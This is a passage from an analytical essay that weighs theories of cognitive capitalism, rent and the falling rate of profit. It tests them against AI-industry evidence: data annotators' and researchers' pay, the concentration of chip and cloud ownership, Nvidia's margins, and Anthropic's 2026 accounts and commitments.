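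A defender of Vercellone could reply that the enclosure now happens after training. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the parameters of their best models secret, charge for access, and forbid customers to use the output to build competing models. Pasquinelli's "knowledge rent" describes this better than Vercellone's argument about patents and copyrights. But any company wants free inputs and exclusive products, so this behavior is weak evidence for a new stage of capitalism.

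Users also get some of the value. Anyone can ask Claude some questions for free, and an author who was paid nothing for the use of their work in training may still save hours of research with it. This is a fair objection to the claim that companies keep all the gains from shared knowledge. It doesn't answer the complaint about pay, because someone who wrote ten books gets the same free answers as someone who contributed nothing to the training data.

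### From cheap labeling to expert work

Annotators make the examples that a company can't find in existing text. Some label images or flag violent passages. Others write ideal answers, compare two replies, or write the criteria for grading a legal memo.

The best-known pay figures come from Kenya. Time magazine reported in January 2023 that workers at Sama, an outsourcing company, took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour for labeling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for OpenAI. OpenAI's contracts with Sama, from late 2021, set a rate of $12.50 an hour, of which the workers got between 11% and 16%. Sama said the rate also covered its buildings, managers, benefits and quality checks. Several workers told Time the material had damaged their mental health.

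American annotators earn much more but are often financially insecure too. In 2025 the Communications Workers of America, a trade union, and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 of them and found median pay of $15 an hour. About a quarter relied on public assistance. The respondents were not a random sample, and the union has an interest in the result, so the survey is better evidence that such conditions exist than of how common they are.

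The people who rated answers for Google's AI products through the contractor GlobalLogic offer a more useful comparison for the split prediction. Wired reported in September 2025 that GlobalLogic's expert raters, many of whom had master's degrees or doctorates, earned $28 to $32 an hour if the company employed them directly. Those it hired through other firms earned $18 to $22 for the same work. The two groups differed in their type of contract, so education can't explain the difference in pay. GlobalLogic had also recently dismissed more than 200 raters.

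At least some companies have been shifting their demand toward experts. As models get better at ordinary tasks, corrections from people without specialist training improve them less. In September 2025, xAI dismissed about 500 general annotators, roughly a third of its annotation team, and said it would increase the number of specialists tenfold, according to Business Insider. Mercor, which recruits doctors, lawyers and other professionals to train models, said the following month that it paid more than 30,000 contractors an average of over $85 an hour.

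Mercor said it paid its contractors more than $1.5 million a day, or about $50 each. At $85 an hour, that is 35 minutes' work. Many contractors probably did nothing on a given day while others worked full shifts, but few can have been earning the $170,000 a year that full-time work at that rate would bring.

Not all of Mercor's work was expert work. In November 2025 it ended a project for Meta that had paid more than 5,000 people about $21 an hour, then offered many of them similar work at $16. Surge AI, a rival with revenue above $1 billion in 2024, also relies on contractors. It was sued in California in 2025 over claims that it wrongly classified them as self-employed to avoid paying benefits.

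Unlike most authors, annotators are paid for their knowledge, but the payment covers only the time they spend passing it on. A lawyer who spends ten hours writing grading criteria for contracts has no claim on revenue from the model's later contract reviews, and may have to compete with the model if it learns the work well enough. The lawyer's position is similar to that of the support agents whose chats trained an assistant, except that the lawyer knows about the arrangement and can turn it down.

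### Researchers paid in shares

Visa applications from early 2025, which Business Insider collected, give a rough idea of salaries at the leading labs. The technical staff listed in them had average base salaries of about $292,000 at OpenAI and $387,500 at Anthropic. The samples are small, with 29 foreign employees at OpenAI and 14 at Anthropic, and the figures leave out stock.

Most of the pay is stock. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's stock compensation averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, which, adjusted for inflation, was more than seven times what Google paid in 2003, before it went public. That average combines researchers and other staff, whose pay differs widely. At the top, Meta offered a 24-year-old researcher, Matt Deitke, about $250 million over four years, according to The New York Times.

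Shares in a private company are hard to sell, so the labs arrange sales to investors. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI employees sold $6.6 billion worth at a $500 billion valuation. A year earlier, investors had valued the company at $157 billion. An employee who received $100,000 of stock at the earlier valuation could have sold it for about $318,000, or less if the company had issued new shares in the meantime. Of that, $100,000 is pay for work and the rest is a return on owning part of the company.

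The researchers closely resemble Vercellone's elite, but their capital is in the company they work for, which goes beyond the dividends and private pensions he had in mind. Their pay also rises with the value of what they make, which counts against the prediction that knowledge would go unpaid.

### Comparing the three groups

| Group | Payment | Share in later earnings | Bargaining position |
|---|---|---|---|
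| Authors in the Anthropic settlement | About $3,000 per book, often split with a publisher | None | Strong because the company had used pirate sites |
| Authors whose printed books Anthropic scanned | A royalty on one new copy, nothing on a used one | None | None over training, under Alsup's ruling |
| Annotators in Kenya, 2021-22 | $1.32 to $2 an hour | None | Weak, since many others could do the work |
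| Expert raters in the United States, 2025 | $18 to $32 an hour | None | Weak despite advanced degrees |
| Professionals working through Mercor, 2025 | Over $85 an hour on average | None | Better while their field is in demand, but with no guaranteed hours |
| Researchers at leading labs, 2025 | Salaries around $300,000 to $400,000, plus stock often worth more | Yes, through shares | Strong, since rivals compete to hire them |

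Payment depends much more on whether people can withhold their work than on how much they contributed. A novelist can't withdraw a published book the way a researcher can leave for a competitor. So the prediction that knowledge will go unpaid holds best for work that already exists and that anyone can buy or download. Mainstream economics predicts the same, because a buyer has no reason to pay more than it must for something already made. This evidence therefore doesn't favor Virno, Vercellone or Pasquinelli over mainstream economics.

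Vercellone's prediction of a split between elite and insecure educated workers fits this industry better. An expert rater with a doctorate who worked full-time at $30 an hour would earn $60,000 a year. OpenAI's average stock award alone was 25 times that. Some of the gap reflects ability, and a doctorate in history doesn't train someone to design models. A full test would need data on how similar people's pay has changed over time, which these figures don't provide. The comparison with Google in 2003 is the only sign that the best-paid workers earn more than their predecessors did.

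Ordinary economics has a good explanation for the researchers' high pay. Sherwin Rosen argued in 1981 that a small advantage in talent can bring an enormous income when one person's work reaches a very large market. If a lab spends $5 billion a year on computing and a researcher finds a way to save 1% of it, the idea is worth $50 million a year, even if many other people could have saved half a percent. Rosen's theory explains high pay without relying on rent, but it is less useful for explaining why people doing the same rating job earned $10 an hour less under a different contract.

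The two explanations have different implications for pay as AI takes over more research, as it has begun to do at Anthropic. Rosen's theory implies that if researchers became easy to replace, new recruits' pay would fall sharply. Those who already held shares would keep their income from the company whether it needed them or not, while annotators would receive nothing more once their contracts ended.

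## Who owns the computing power for AI

Vercellone expected educated workers to depend less and less on the owners of machinery, and those owners to live increasingly on rent. A researcher who leaves an AI lab can take ideas along but not the lab's computers. The companies that make and own AI chips are a good test of both predictions. Most of them publish accounts, and Epoch AI, a research group, estimates who has the chips.

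### From lithography to the cloud

The Dutch company ASML builds the only machines that print the finest circuit patterns, using extreme ultraviolet light. TSMC in Taiwan uses these machines to manufacture chips that Nvidia, AMD and Google design. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Cloud companies install the finished chips in data centers and use them or rent them out. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use.

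The operating margin in the table is the percentage of revenue left after running costs, before interest and tax.

| Stage | Company | Market share | Operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography | ASML | All extreme ultraviolet machines | About 35% (2025) |
| Manufacture | TSMC | About 70% of contract chipmaking (2025) | 54% (last quarter of 2025) |
| Memory | SK Hynix | More than half of high-bandwidth memory (2025) | 58% (last quarter of 2025) |
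| Chip design | Nvidia | 65.5% of computing power shipped (last quarter of 2025) | 67% (quarter to October 2026) |
| Chip design | Google | 22% | Not published |
| Chip design | AMD | 5% | 17% (last quarter of 2025) |
| Cloud | Amazon Web Services | 29% (late 2025) | 39% (third quarter of 2026) |
| Cloud | Microsoft | 20% | Not published for its Azure cloud |
| Cloud | Google Cloud | 13% | 30% (last quarter of 2025) |

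The chip designers' shares come from the chart publisher Voronoi and measure the computing power of the chips each company shipped, not revenue. They understate Nvidia's position as a seller because Google and Amazon kept most of their own chips. Among Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, which sell chips to others, Nvidia shipped 89% of the computing power. The margins for TSMC, SK Hynix and AMD are company-wide and include products that have little to do with AI.

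### How concentrated is ownership?

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and ten equal firms score 1,000. American antitrust authorities call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. For chip suppliers in the last quarter of 2025, including Amazon and Huawei, the index was:

65.6² + 21.6² + 5.0² + 4.9² + 2.9² ≈ 4,800

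Ownership of the chips is much less concentrated. Epoch AI converts every chip into the equivalent number of Nvidia's H100 processors and puts the world total at around 20 million, in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Google owned about 5 million at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026) gives the estimates for the next four: just under 3.5 million for Microsoft, 2.5 million for Amazon, 2.25 million for Meta and just over 1 million for Oracle. In percentages of the total, the five contribute:

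25² + 17.5² + 12.5² + 11.25² + 5² ≈ 1,240

If no other owner is larger than Oracle, the rest can add at most about 140 to the index, which puts it between roughly 1,240 and 1,380. That is moderate concentration by antitrust standards, but it is rising. The five companies' combined share went from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. All Chinese companies together had just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or computing power they rent abroad.

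A startup looking for computing power has fewer choices than these figures imply, since Meta, for example, has no cloud business. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of chokepoints in the supply chain, gives a concentration index of 1,410 for cloud companies and about 1,150 for the use of leading AI models on one platform. It describes models and clouds as the least concentrated parts of the chain. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), which counts business relationships instead of sales, also finds hardware more concentrated than models.

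Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains other limits of its estimates. A cloud company may share ownership of a data center with outside investors or have pledged it as security for a loan. Converting chips into H100 equivalents compares their top speeds, not how well they do a particular job.

### The return of machinery

The four largest buyers plan to spend up to $740 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, based on company figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). Amazon plans to spend about $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. Tom's Hardware put their total for 2025 at about $410 billion. Some of Amazon's spending goes to warehouses, but data centers account for most of the growth. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projected that spending by the largest cloud and data center companies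 would pass $1 trillion in 2027.

Bloomberg counted more than $3 trillion in future commitments by these four companies and Oracle, as The Next Web reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). That total includes leases lasting up to 30 years and some spending unrelated to AI, so it can't be compared with a single year's investment.

This is a serious problem for Vercellone, who held that the knowledge of living workers had displaced fixed capital as the main source of value. He relied on estimates that intangible capital, most of it education, training and health, had overtaken physical capital. In his defense, American schools and universities still spend about twice as much a year as these four companies plan to invest. But his claim concerned the most advanced parts of the economy, where companies are now buying machinery on a scale he did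 not expect.

The machinery also makes knowledge workers less independent. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI had the use of about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. That was more than 400 for each of its roughly 4,000 employees, or over $6 million of chips per employee at $15,000 apiece. About half of this computing power served customers, but even the other half is far more than a group of researchers could buy with their savings. They can leave for a rival, and many have become rich by doing so, but to work without any employer they would have to persuade an investor or a cloud company to pay for the machines.

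Marx's emphasis on machinery fits the boom in computing power better than Vercellone's account does. A trained model running in a rented data center is a good example of knowledge that workers encounter as somebody else's property. But mainstream economics can explain the boom too, because firms buy more of an input when it becomes more useful. The boom is therefore evidence against Vercellone but only weak evidence for Marx.

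Nvidia, however, is an awkward case for Marx's account too, because it has the highest margin in the table but owns very little machinery. Nvidia (2026) reported $14.3 billion of property and equipment in July, and it spent $7.1 billion on research and development in that quarter, compared with $2.7 billion on equipment and intangible assets. Its engineers design the chips and write the software, while TSMC and others own the factories. In that respect Nvidia resembles Vercellone's knowledge economy, but its engineers work for managers who choose the products, and shareholders receive most of the gain.

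### How much Nvidia earns above a normal return

In the quarter to July 2026, Nvidia made an operating profit of $63.7 billion. It had about $170 billion of assets, excluding cash and investments. Adding a generous $100 billion for past research, which mostly does not appear on a balance sheet, brings the total to $270 billion. A normal return of 10% a year on that would be about $7 billion a quarter, so nearly nine tenths of the profit was above normal. Failed competitors would need to lose more than $200 billion a year to bring the whole industry's return down to normal, and losses on that scale have not happened.

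These extra profits could be rent, or they could come from a temporary lead over rivals. The gross margin, the percentage of revenue left after the direct cost of the products, has stayed high.

| Quarter ending in October | Revenue | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $18.1 billion | 75% (adjusted) |
| 2024 | $35.1 billion | 74.6% |
| 2025 | $57.0 billion | 73.4% |
| 2026 | $115.8 billion | 74.8% |

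The first row is from Morningstar and the others are from Nvidia's own reports. The one large interruption came in early 2025, when the margin fell to about 60%. New American export rules had stopped Nvidia from selling chips it had designed for China, and it took a $4.5 billion charge on them. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* shows that Nvidia expects a margin of 71% to 72% in the quarter to January 2027. Rising costs are the likely reason, since Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, connects them with a change in Nvidia's pricing strategy.

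Nvidia's three years of margins at about 75% are weaker evidence of rent than they would be if it had kept selling the same chip. It followed the H100 with a generation called Blackwell, and in 2026 with Vera Rubin. Each generation's advantage fades, and Amazon cut its rental price for H100 machines by 44% in June 2025. But H100 rents rose again when computing power ran short in early 2026, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. An old machine that becomes more expensive because buyers can't get enough new ones looks more like scarce land than like a power loom after competitors have caught up.

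### Rival chips and the limits of the factories

Google has gone furthest in replacing Nvidia's chips with its own. Its processors, called TPUs, provide almost 4 million of its 5 million H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI attributes its lead in computing power to them. Nvidia's margin has hardly fallen, but in-house chips may be affecting who buys from it. In the quarter to October 2026, Nvidia sold $60.1 billion of data center products to the largest cloud and internet companies and $47.5 billion to everyone else, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Sales to everyone else had nearly tripled in a year, while the published growth rates imply that sales to the largest companies, some of which design their own chips, rose by about 71%. The largest companies also pay less per chip than other customers, according to Epoch AI.

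Much of the scarcity comes from limited manufacturing capacity. An industry analyst cited by Epoch AI claimed that Google had to buy large numbers of Nvidia chips because it couldn't get enough TPUs made. If so, Google had a competitive design and was free to compete, but lacked the manufacturing capacity. A shortage also raised the margin of the memory maker SK Hynix to 58%. The company had made a large operating loss in 2023, which would not have happened if it had a secure rent.

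High prices are also relieving the shortage, which enclosing common fields never did. Emberson calculates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Chip buyers keep running short because their demand has grown even faster. Rent in Vercellone's sense depends on a scarcity that payment doesn't reduce, so by that standard most of what these buyers pay is not rent.

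But factory limits can't explain why Nvidia earns so much more than AMD, which uses the same chip manufacturer and buys the same kind of memory. In the quarter to October 2026, Nvidia took in $116 billion for products that cost it about $29 billion to supply. At AMD's gross margin, which was 54% at the end of 2025, those products would have brought in about $63 billion. The comparison is rough because AMD also sells cheaper chips for personal computers. Still, a large part of the $53 billion difference must come from some advantage Nvidia has over AMD.

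Some of Nvidia's margin comes from a better product, which Marx would count as a source of extra surplus value. Another part comes from CUDA, the software that programmers have used since 2007 to run their work on Nvidia's chips. Rivals can write an alternative, and Google has, but a customer who switches must adapt years of code. Nvidia also excludes rivals directly, through a license that forbids people to use the output of its tools to translate programs for other companies' chips. Since AI models now write so much software, adapting code should get easier, and Nvidia's margin should fall if the difficulty of switching protected it.

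Nvidia has other ways to limit competition. Its commitments to suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in a single quarter. Orders that large persuade suppliers to build new factories, but they can also leave less of the existing capacity for competitors. In December 2025, Nvidia licensed the technology of Groq, a startup with a rival chip for running models, and hired its founder. CNBC valued the deal at about $20 billion. By August 2026, Nvidia was producing a Groq chip.

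Governments exclude companies too. The Netherlands does not let ASML sell its extreme ultraviolet machines to China, which protects TSMC from Chinese competitors. American export rules have kept Nvidia's best chips out of China, which helped Huawei overtake Nvidia in 2025 as the country's leading source of AI computing power.

On this evidence, rent is part of Nvidia's profit but probably not most of it. Much of the profit comes from technical leadership and a shortage of factory capacity, both of which could disappear. The rent prediction would gain support if the margin stayed at 75% even after capacity caught up with demand and competitors offered equally good chips.

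### Cloud margins and the cost of capital

Parekh (2026) reports in *‘The Gang’s All Here’ in AI* that Amazon Web Services had about $46 billion of revenue and $18 billion of operating profit in the third quarter of 2026. Its 39% margin on sales is high, as Nvidia's is, but a cloud company needs far more equipment. At an annual rate of $72 billion, the profit would be an 18% return on assets of $400 billion, but only about 10% on $700 billion. Amazon is spending more than $200 billion a year, so the assets could grow from $400 billion to $700 billion fairly quickly. Unless profit grows with them, the apparent rent would shrink to an ordinary return.

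The profit also depends on how long the chips last. If a company buys $60 billion of chips and expects to use them for six years, it subtracts $10 billion a year from its profit. If they are worth using for only four years, it should subtract $15 billion a year. Cloud companies won't know for some years whether they estimated the chips' useful life correctly.

So far, the companies that own the computing power are spending more than they take in. Amazon reported free cash flow, the money left after investment, of minus $42.4 billion, and The Next Web reported that Alphabet's and Meta's had also turned negative. If these companies have to replace their equipment every few years while competing with one another, they are not the rentiers Vercellone described.

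### Suppliers that own their customers

Chip makers and cloud companies have bought large stakes in the AI labs that are their customers. In *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, Siegler (2026) sees these stakes as hedges in case the investors' own AI work fails, and suspects that the investors have avoided taking control only because doing so would attract regulators.

| Supplier | Lab | Investment | What the lab agreed to buy |
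|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | OpenAI | About 27% of the company (October 2025) | $250 billion of cloud services |
| Amazon | OpenAI | Up to $50 billion (February 2026) | $100 billion more of cloud services over eight years |
| Nvidia and Microsoft | Anthropic | Up to $10 billion and $5 billion (November 2025) | $30 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, running on Nvidia chips |
| AMD | OpenAI | The right to acquire up to 160 million AMD shares (October 2025) | Enough AMD chips to draw 6 gigawatts of power |

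In the last deal the supplier, AMD, offered its customer, OpenAI, a stake of up to a tenth of AMD instead of taking a stake in OpenAI. OpenAI gets the shares only as it buys the chips and AMD's share price rises. AMD is not collecting rent if it has to offer this much to win an order, and the offer suggests that it is hard to draw customers away from Nvidia.

These arrangements make it harder to tell how profitable the chips are. Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in a lab, and the lab spends it all on the chip maker's chips, which cost $2.5 billion to make. The chip maker reports a gross profit of $7.5 billion. But its $10 billion has only come back to it, so in effect it has exchanged chips that cost it $2.5 billion for a stake in the lab. If the stake turns out to be worth $2.5 billion, the chip maker has made no profit on the exchange.

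Nvidia held about $94 billion of shares and other stakes in companies in July 2026, after spending $42.4 billion on them in six months. Gains on these investments made up about 17% of its pre-tax profit in that period. It also announced plans with six financial firms to raise over $500 billion from other investors for AI infrastructure. Most of its revenue still comes from customers who pay with their own money, so circular deals can't explain its 75% margin. But because of these deals, a fall in the labs' value would hurt both Nvidia's investments and its sales.

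### Technofeudalism and its critics

The economist Cédric Durand argued in *Technoféodalisme* (2020) that large digital companies earn more by capturing value than by producing it. They control data, software and standards that others can't do without, and users become as tied to a platform as peasants were to an estate. His best evidence comes from before the AI boom, when large companies had high profits and weak investment. He and William Milberg also described how a company that owns designs and software can expand at little cost while its suppliers have to pay for new factories. Nvidia fits that description, except that its suppliers are doing very well. TSMC's margin is 54%, higher than one would expect if another company were capturing its value. The $740 billion of planned spending in one year is also hard to reconcile with the idea that dominant companies have lost interest in investing.

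Yanis Varoufakis, a former Greek finance minister, goes further in *Technofeudalism* (2023) and argues that capitalism has already ended. He says the owners of "cloud capital", the networked machines and software that steer people's behavior, have replaced markets with private fiefs and profit with "cloud rent". His best example is Apple's app store, where Apple can take up to 30% of a developer's sales because for years developers had no other way to reach iPhone users. AI companies are less dependent on any one owner of computing power because they can bargain with several suppliers. SpaceX, which owns data centers through its AI business, now rents capacity to both Anthropic and Google. Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider until January 2025, and gave up its remaining right of first refusal that October.

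The writer Evgeny Morozov attacked both versions in *Critique of Techno-Feudal Reason* (2022). He argued that Google is a capitalist firm rather than an idle landlord, because it invests heavily to produce things such as search results and competes with other companies for the proceeds. In his view, capitalists have always used political power and free resources when they could, so the system doesn't need a new name when they do so again. The spending of 2025 and 2026 strongly supports his argument, and Google's decision to design its own chips is what Marx would expect of a capitalist with an expensive supplier.

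Morozov refutes the claim that these companies play no role in production. His argument doesn't settle whether they earn rent, because heavy investment explains how a company got its advantage but not why nobody else can copy it.

The economist Cecilia Rikap offers a more useful theory for that question. In *Capitalism, Power and Innovation* (2021), she argues that a few companies have become intellectual monopolies. They organize research among universities and startups and turn the results into assets that only they control. Her best evidence is that companies such as Microsoft write many scientific papers with outside researchers but co-own hardly any patents with them. She has also argued that big technology companies can use money and access to computing power to steer AI startups without owning a majority of them.

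The investments in OpenAI and Anthropic and the deal with Groq fit Rikap's account. In November 2026, Nvidia announced an agreement to buy Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data. If Nvidia kept the site equally open to users of other chips, the purchase would be weak evidence for her account. Favoring its own chips there would turn a common resource into a private advantage, much as Vercellone described. Some evidence counts against Rikap: labs now have several backers where they once had one, and the computing power they depend on is a physical product that competitors are racing to supply. Her theory fits Nvidia's software and acquisitions better than it fits the cloud companies.

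A fall in demand would distinguish these views more clearly than the boom has. Durand, Varoufakis and Rikap would expect the dominant companies to keep their margins, because they attribute these to control. If Morozov is right, competition and idle data centers would lower prices, as usually happens after overinvestment. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that strong companies could absorb weak ones after a crash, as happened with American railroads. Margins might then fall at first and recover once fewer owners were left, so a collapse in prices would count against the rent prediction only if it outlasted the bust. Nvidia shows no sign of a bust yet. In November it raised its forecast of revenue growth for the year to January 2028 from 70% to 75%, according to Wheatley (2026), in *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations*.

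## Where a frontier lab's revenue goes

Nvidia and the cloud companies can keep earning high margins only while someone keeps paying for AI. Anthropic's accounts show where that money goes, because the company rents nearly all its computing power and had to publish its accounts in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. If profit is turning into rent, as Vercellone claims, a leading lab seems a likely place to find it. The accounts also help test Marx's older forecast that profits fall as employers spend more on machinery relative to wages.

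### A dollar of revenue in the third quarter of 2026

Anthropic took in $17.0 billion from July to September 2026, about twelve times as much as a year earlier, and made an operating loss of $567 million, as Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports. Its operating costs were therefore about $17.5 billion:

17.52 / 16.96 ≈ 1.03

The company spent $1.03 for every dollar it received from customers. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) gives the amounts for computing and staff. Subtracting these and a $2.0 billion charge for matching employees' charitable donations from total spending leaves $3.9 billion for everything else.

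| Use of revenue | Billions of dollars | Cents per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Computing and infrastructure | 9.9 | 58 |
| Staff, paid in stock | 1.1 | 6 |
| Staff, paid in cash | 0.6 | 4 |
| Matching employees' donations | 2.0 | 12 |
| Everything else | 3.9 | 23 |
| Operating loss | −0.6 | −3 |

Some of the 23 cents for everything else also goes to cloud companies, which resell Claude and keep part of the price. According to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026), Anthropic counts the full price as revenue and the reseller's part as a marketing cost. If resellers received half of the $3.9 billion, suppliers and cloud companies together would get about 70 cents of each dollar.

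The fairest profit figure for the business that quarter is probably $1.4 billion, or 8 cents per dollar of revenue, which counts stock pay as a cost and leaves out only the donations. Anthropic prefers an adjusted profit of $2.5 billion, or 15 cents per dollar, which leaves out stock pay too. Neither item cost any cash in the quarter, but stock is pay for work, and existing shareholders bear the cost when the company issues more of it.

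OpenAI's costs were much higher relative to its revenue in 2025. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter capefearadvisors, puts them at $34 billion on revenue of about $13 billion, or $2.60 per dollar of revenue. Close to half of the $34 billion went to Microsoft, which owns a large part of OpenAI, so OpenAI paid Microsoft more than it received from all its customers. For the same year, Epoch AI estimated Anthropic's costs at $9.7 billion on revenue of $4.5 billion, or about $2.16 per dollar.

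### What suppliers and shareholders receive

Anthropic buys computing power from several rivals. It agreed to spend more than $100 billion with Amazon over ten years and to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month through 2029 (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The payments to SpaceX, which trains models that compete with Claude, would alone equal 22% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic has committed about $121 billion to Google's cloud.

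Anthropic spent $5.0 billion, about half of the quarter's computing bill, on capacity it rented at short notice. The company said this capacity cost "significantly more" than capacity under its long contracts but didn't publish the difference. If the long-term price was a third lower than the short-notice price, paying it instead would have saved Anthropic $1.7 billion and produced an operating profit of $1.1 billion. In that case, the shortage of computing power would have moved about 10 cents of each dollar of revenue from Anthropic to its suppliers.

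Shareholders received no profit from the quarter, but their shares became more valuable, and that increase produced most of Anthropic's net loss of $23.3 billion. The company had borrowed through convertible notes, which investors can exchange for shares. If investors lend $10 billion this way and the shares they can claim double in value, the company must record a $20 billion debt and a $10 billion expense, although it has paid nobody anything. *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (EconoTimes, 2026) puts such charges at $21.9 billion for the quarter. Computing costs can explain only the much smaller operating loss, although Rubio-Licht (2026), in *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem*, largely blames them for the net loss.

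Amazon both supplies Anthropic with computing and owns shares in it. It raised the value of its Anthropic stake by $50.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. That was about nine times what Anthropic spent on computing from all its suppliers in the same quarter. Amazon can turn the full gain into cash only if someone buys its shares at the higher price.

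On November 18, Anthropic priced its initial public offering at $83 a share (Anthropic, 2026). At that price, the company receives about $79 billion before fees from 956 million new shares, and existing holders receive about $2 billion for the shares they are selling. The price valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*), up from $965 billion in May.

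The money from new shareholders, like the money from customers, is likely to go to suppliers. Anthropic has $69.8 billion of commitments due in the twelve months after September, almost all for computing, and the share sale would pay for all of them.

### Commitments equal to 13 years of revenue

By early November, Anthropic had signed contracts to spend about $895 billion. Revenue in the third quarter ran at $67.8 billion a year:

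895.4 / (4 × 16.956) ≈ 13.2 years

According to EconoTimes, half of the $895 billion falls due by the end of 2030 and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. Contracts that Anthropic could end, or that will start only if certain conditions are met, account for $214 billion of the total. The remaining $681 billion equals about 10 years of revenue. Anthropic also expects to pay $150 billion to $175 billion under agreements that have no fixed amount, which the total doesn't include.

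Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile for investors, puts revenue under contract but not yet earned at $13.8 billion, less than 2% of Anthropic's own spending commitments. Most customers pay for what they use and can leave, whereas some of Anthropic's computing contracts require it to pay even for capacity it doesn't use. According to Sacra, the legal software company Spellbook moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic began competing with it.

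If Anthropic continues to spend 58% of its revenue on computing, its revenue must average about $180 billion a year through 2030 to cover its commitments for that period. That is 2.7 times the third-quarter rate, but revenue grew by 47% in a single quarter, so the target is less demanding than it sounds.

The company could also survive for a while without growing. If revenue stayed at $68 billion a year and costs other than computing took $18 billion of it in cash, $50 billion a year would be left for computing. That would cover about $210 billion of the commitments by the end of 2030, leaving nearly $240 billion uncovered. Anthropic had $147 billion in cash, investments and unused credit in September. The share sale raises that to about $226 billion, which would run out in late 2030. The additional agreements would use up the money sooner, and canceling contracts would make it last longer.

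### Marx's law of the falling rate of profit

In the third volume of *Capital*, Marx argued that competition makes employers use more and more machinery per worker, and that this tends to lower the rate of profit. With c for constant capital (machinery and materials), v for wages and s for surplus value:

rate of profit = s / (c + v)

In Marx's example, wages are 100 and surplus value is 100. If machinery and materials cost 100, the rate of profit is 100/200, or 50%. If they cost 400, the rate is 100/500, or 20%. Workers produce the same surplus in both cases, but employers must invest more capital to get it. Each employer still buys the machinery to gain extra surplus value, and once rivals buy it too, they all have more capital tied up in equipment.

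Marx called the fall in the rate of profit a tendency because other changes work against it. Employers can get more surplus from each worker by making work longer or more intense, or by pushing wages down. Unemployment keeps labor cheap, which preserves trades that use little machinery. Foreign trade brings in cheaper food and materials. Machinery itself also gets cheaper. If equipment and materials that cost 400 now cost 200, the rate of profit rises from 20% to 33%. Marx added that shareholders in large enterprises such as railways accept dividends below the average rate of profit, so these enterprises don't pull the average down. Anthropic has so far paid its investors no dividends.

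Defenders of the law point out that employers can gain only so much from lower wages. In the example, workers add 200 of new value. If machinery and materials cost 800, the rate of profit can't exceed 200/800, or 25%, even if people work for nothing. The argument is sound if the cost of machinery per worker keeps rising. Heinrich objects that Marx never showed this cost must rise faster than the surplus from each worker, since higher productivity also makes machines cheaper.

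The economist Nobuo Okishio made a stronger objection in 1961. He proved that if real wages stay the same and firms adopt only methods that cut their costs, the average rate of profit rises. Some Marxists reply that he valued old machines at their new, lower prices, while firms have to recover what they originally paid. The difference matters for AI chips, which can lose much of their value within a few years.

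### Has machinery lowered Anthropic's profits?

Anthropic's spending on rented computing power, which corresponds to Marx's constant capital, has grown much faster than its spending on staff. The figures below combine data from Rijo, Dina, Sacra and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026).

| Quarter of 2026 | Computing | Staff | Computing per dollar of staff costs | Operating profit as a share of revenue |
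|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $3.4 billion | $1.3 billion | $2.6 | −35% |
| Second | $5.6 billion | $1.9 billion | $3.0 | 8% |
| Third | $9.9 billion | $1.7 billion | $5.8 | −3% |

Staff costs fell in the third quarter partly because employees had finished earning some of their stock options. The ratio would still have been 5.3 if staff costs had stayed at the second quarter's level.

Anthropic's employees also use Claude heavily. *AI spend behaves like payroll (Anthropic)* (Neely, 2026) reports that in April the company's internal use of Claude, valued at list prices, exceeded its monthly staff costs excluding stock. Anthropic doesn't pay list prices, so this shows how much its staff use Claude, not what it costs to run.

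Profit improved sharply in the second quarter, when revenue more than doubled, so it didn't fall steadily as the ratio rose. The third-quarter loss came from the donations; without them the margin would have been about 8% again. The adjusted margin dropped from 19% to 15%, mainly because of expensive short-term computing. That drop is weak evidence that profit is falling across the industry, because the money went to suppliers. These margins also differ from Marx's rate of profit because they compare profit with revenue rather than with the capital invested.

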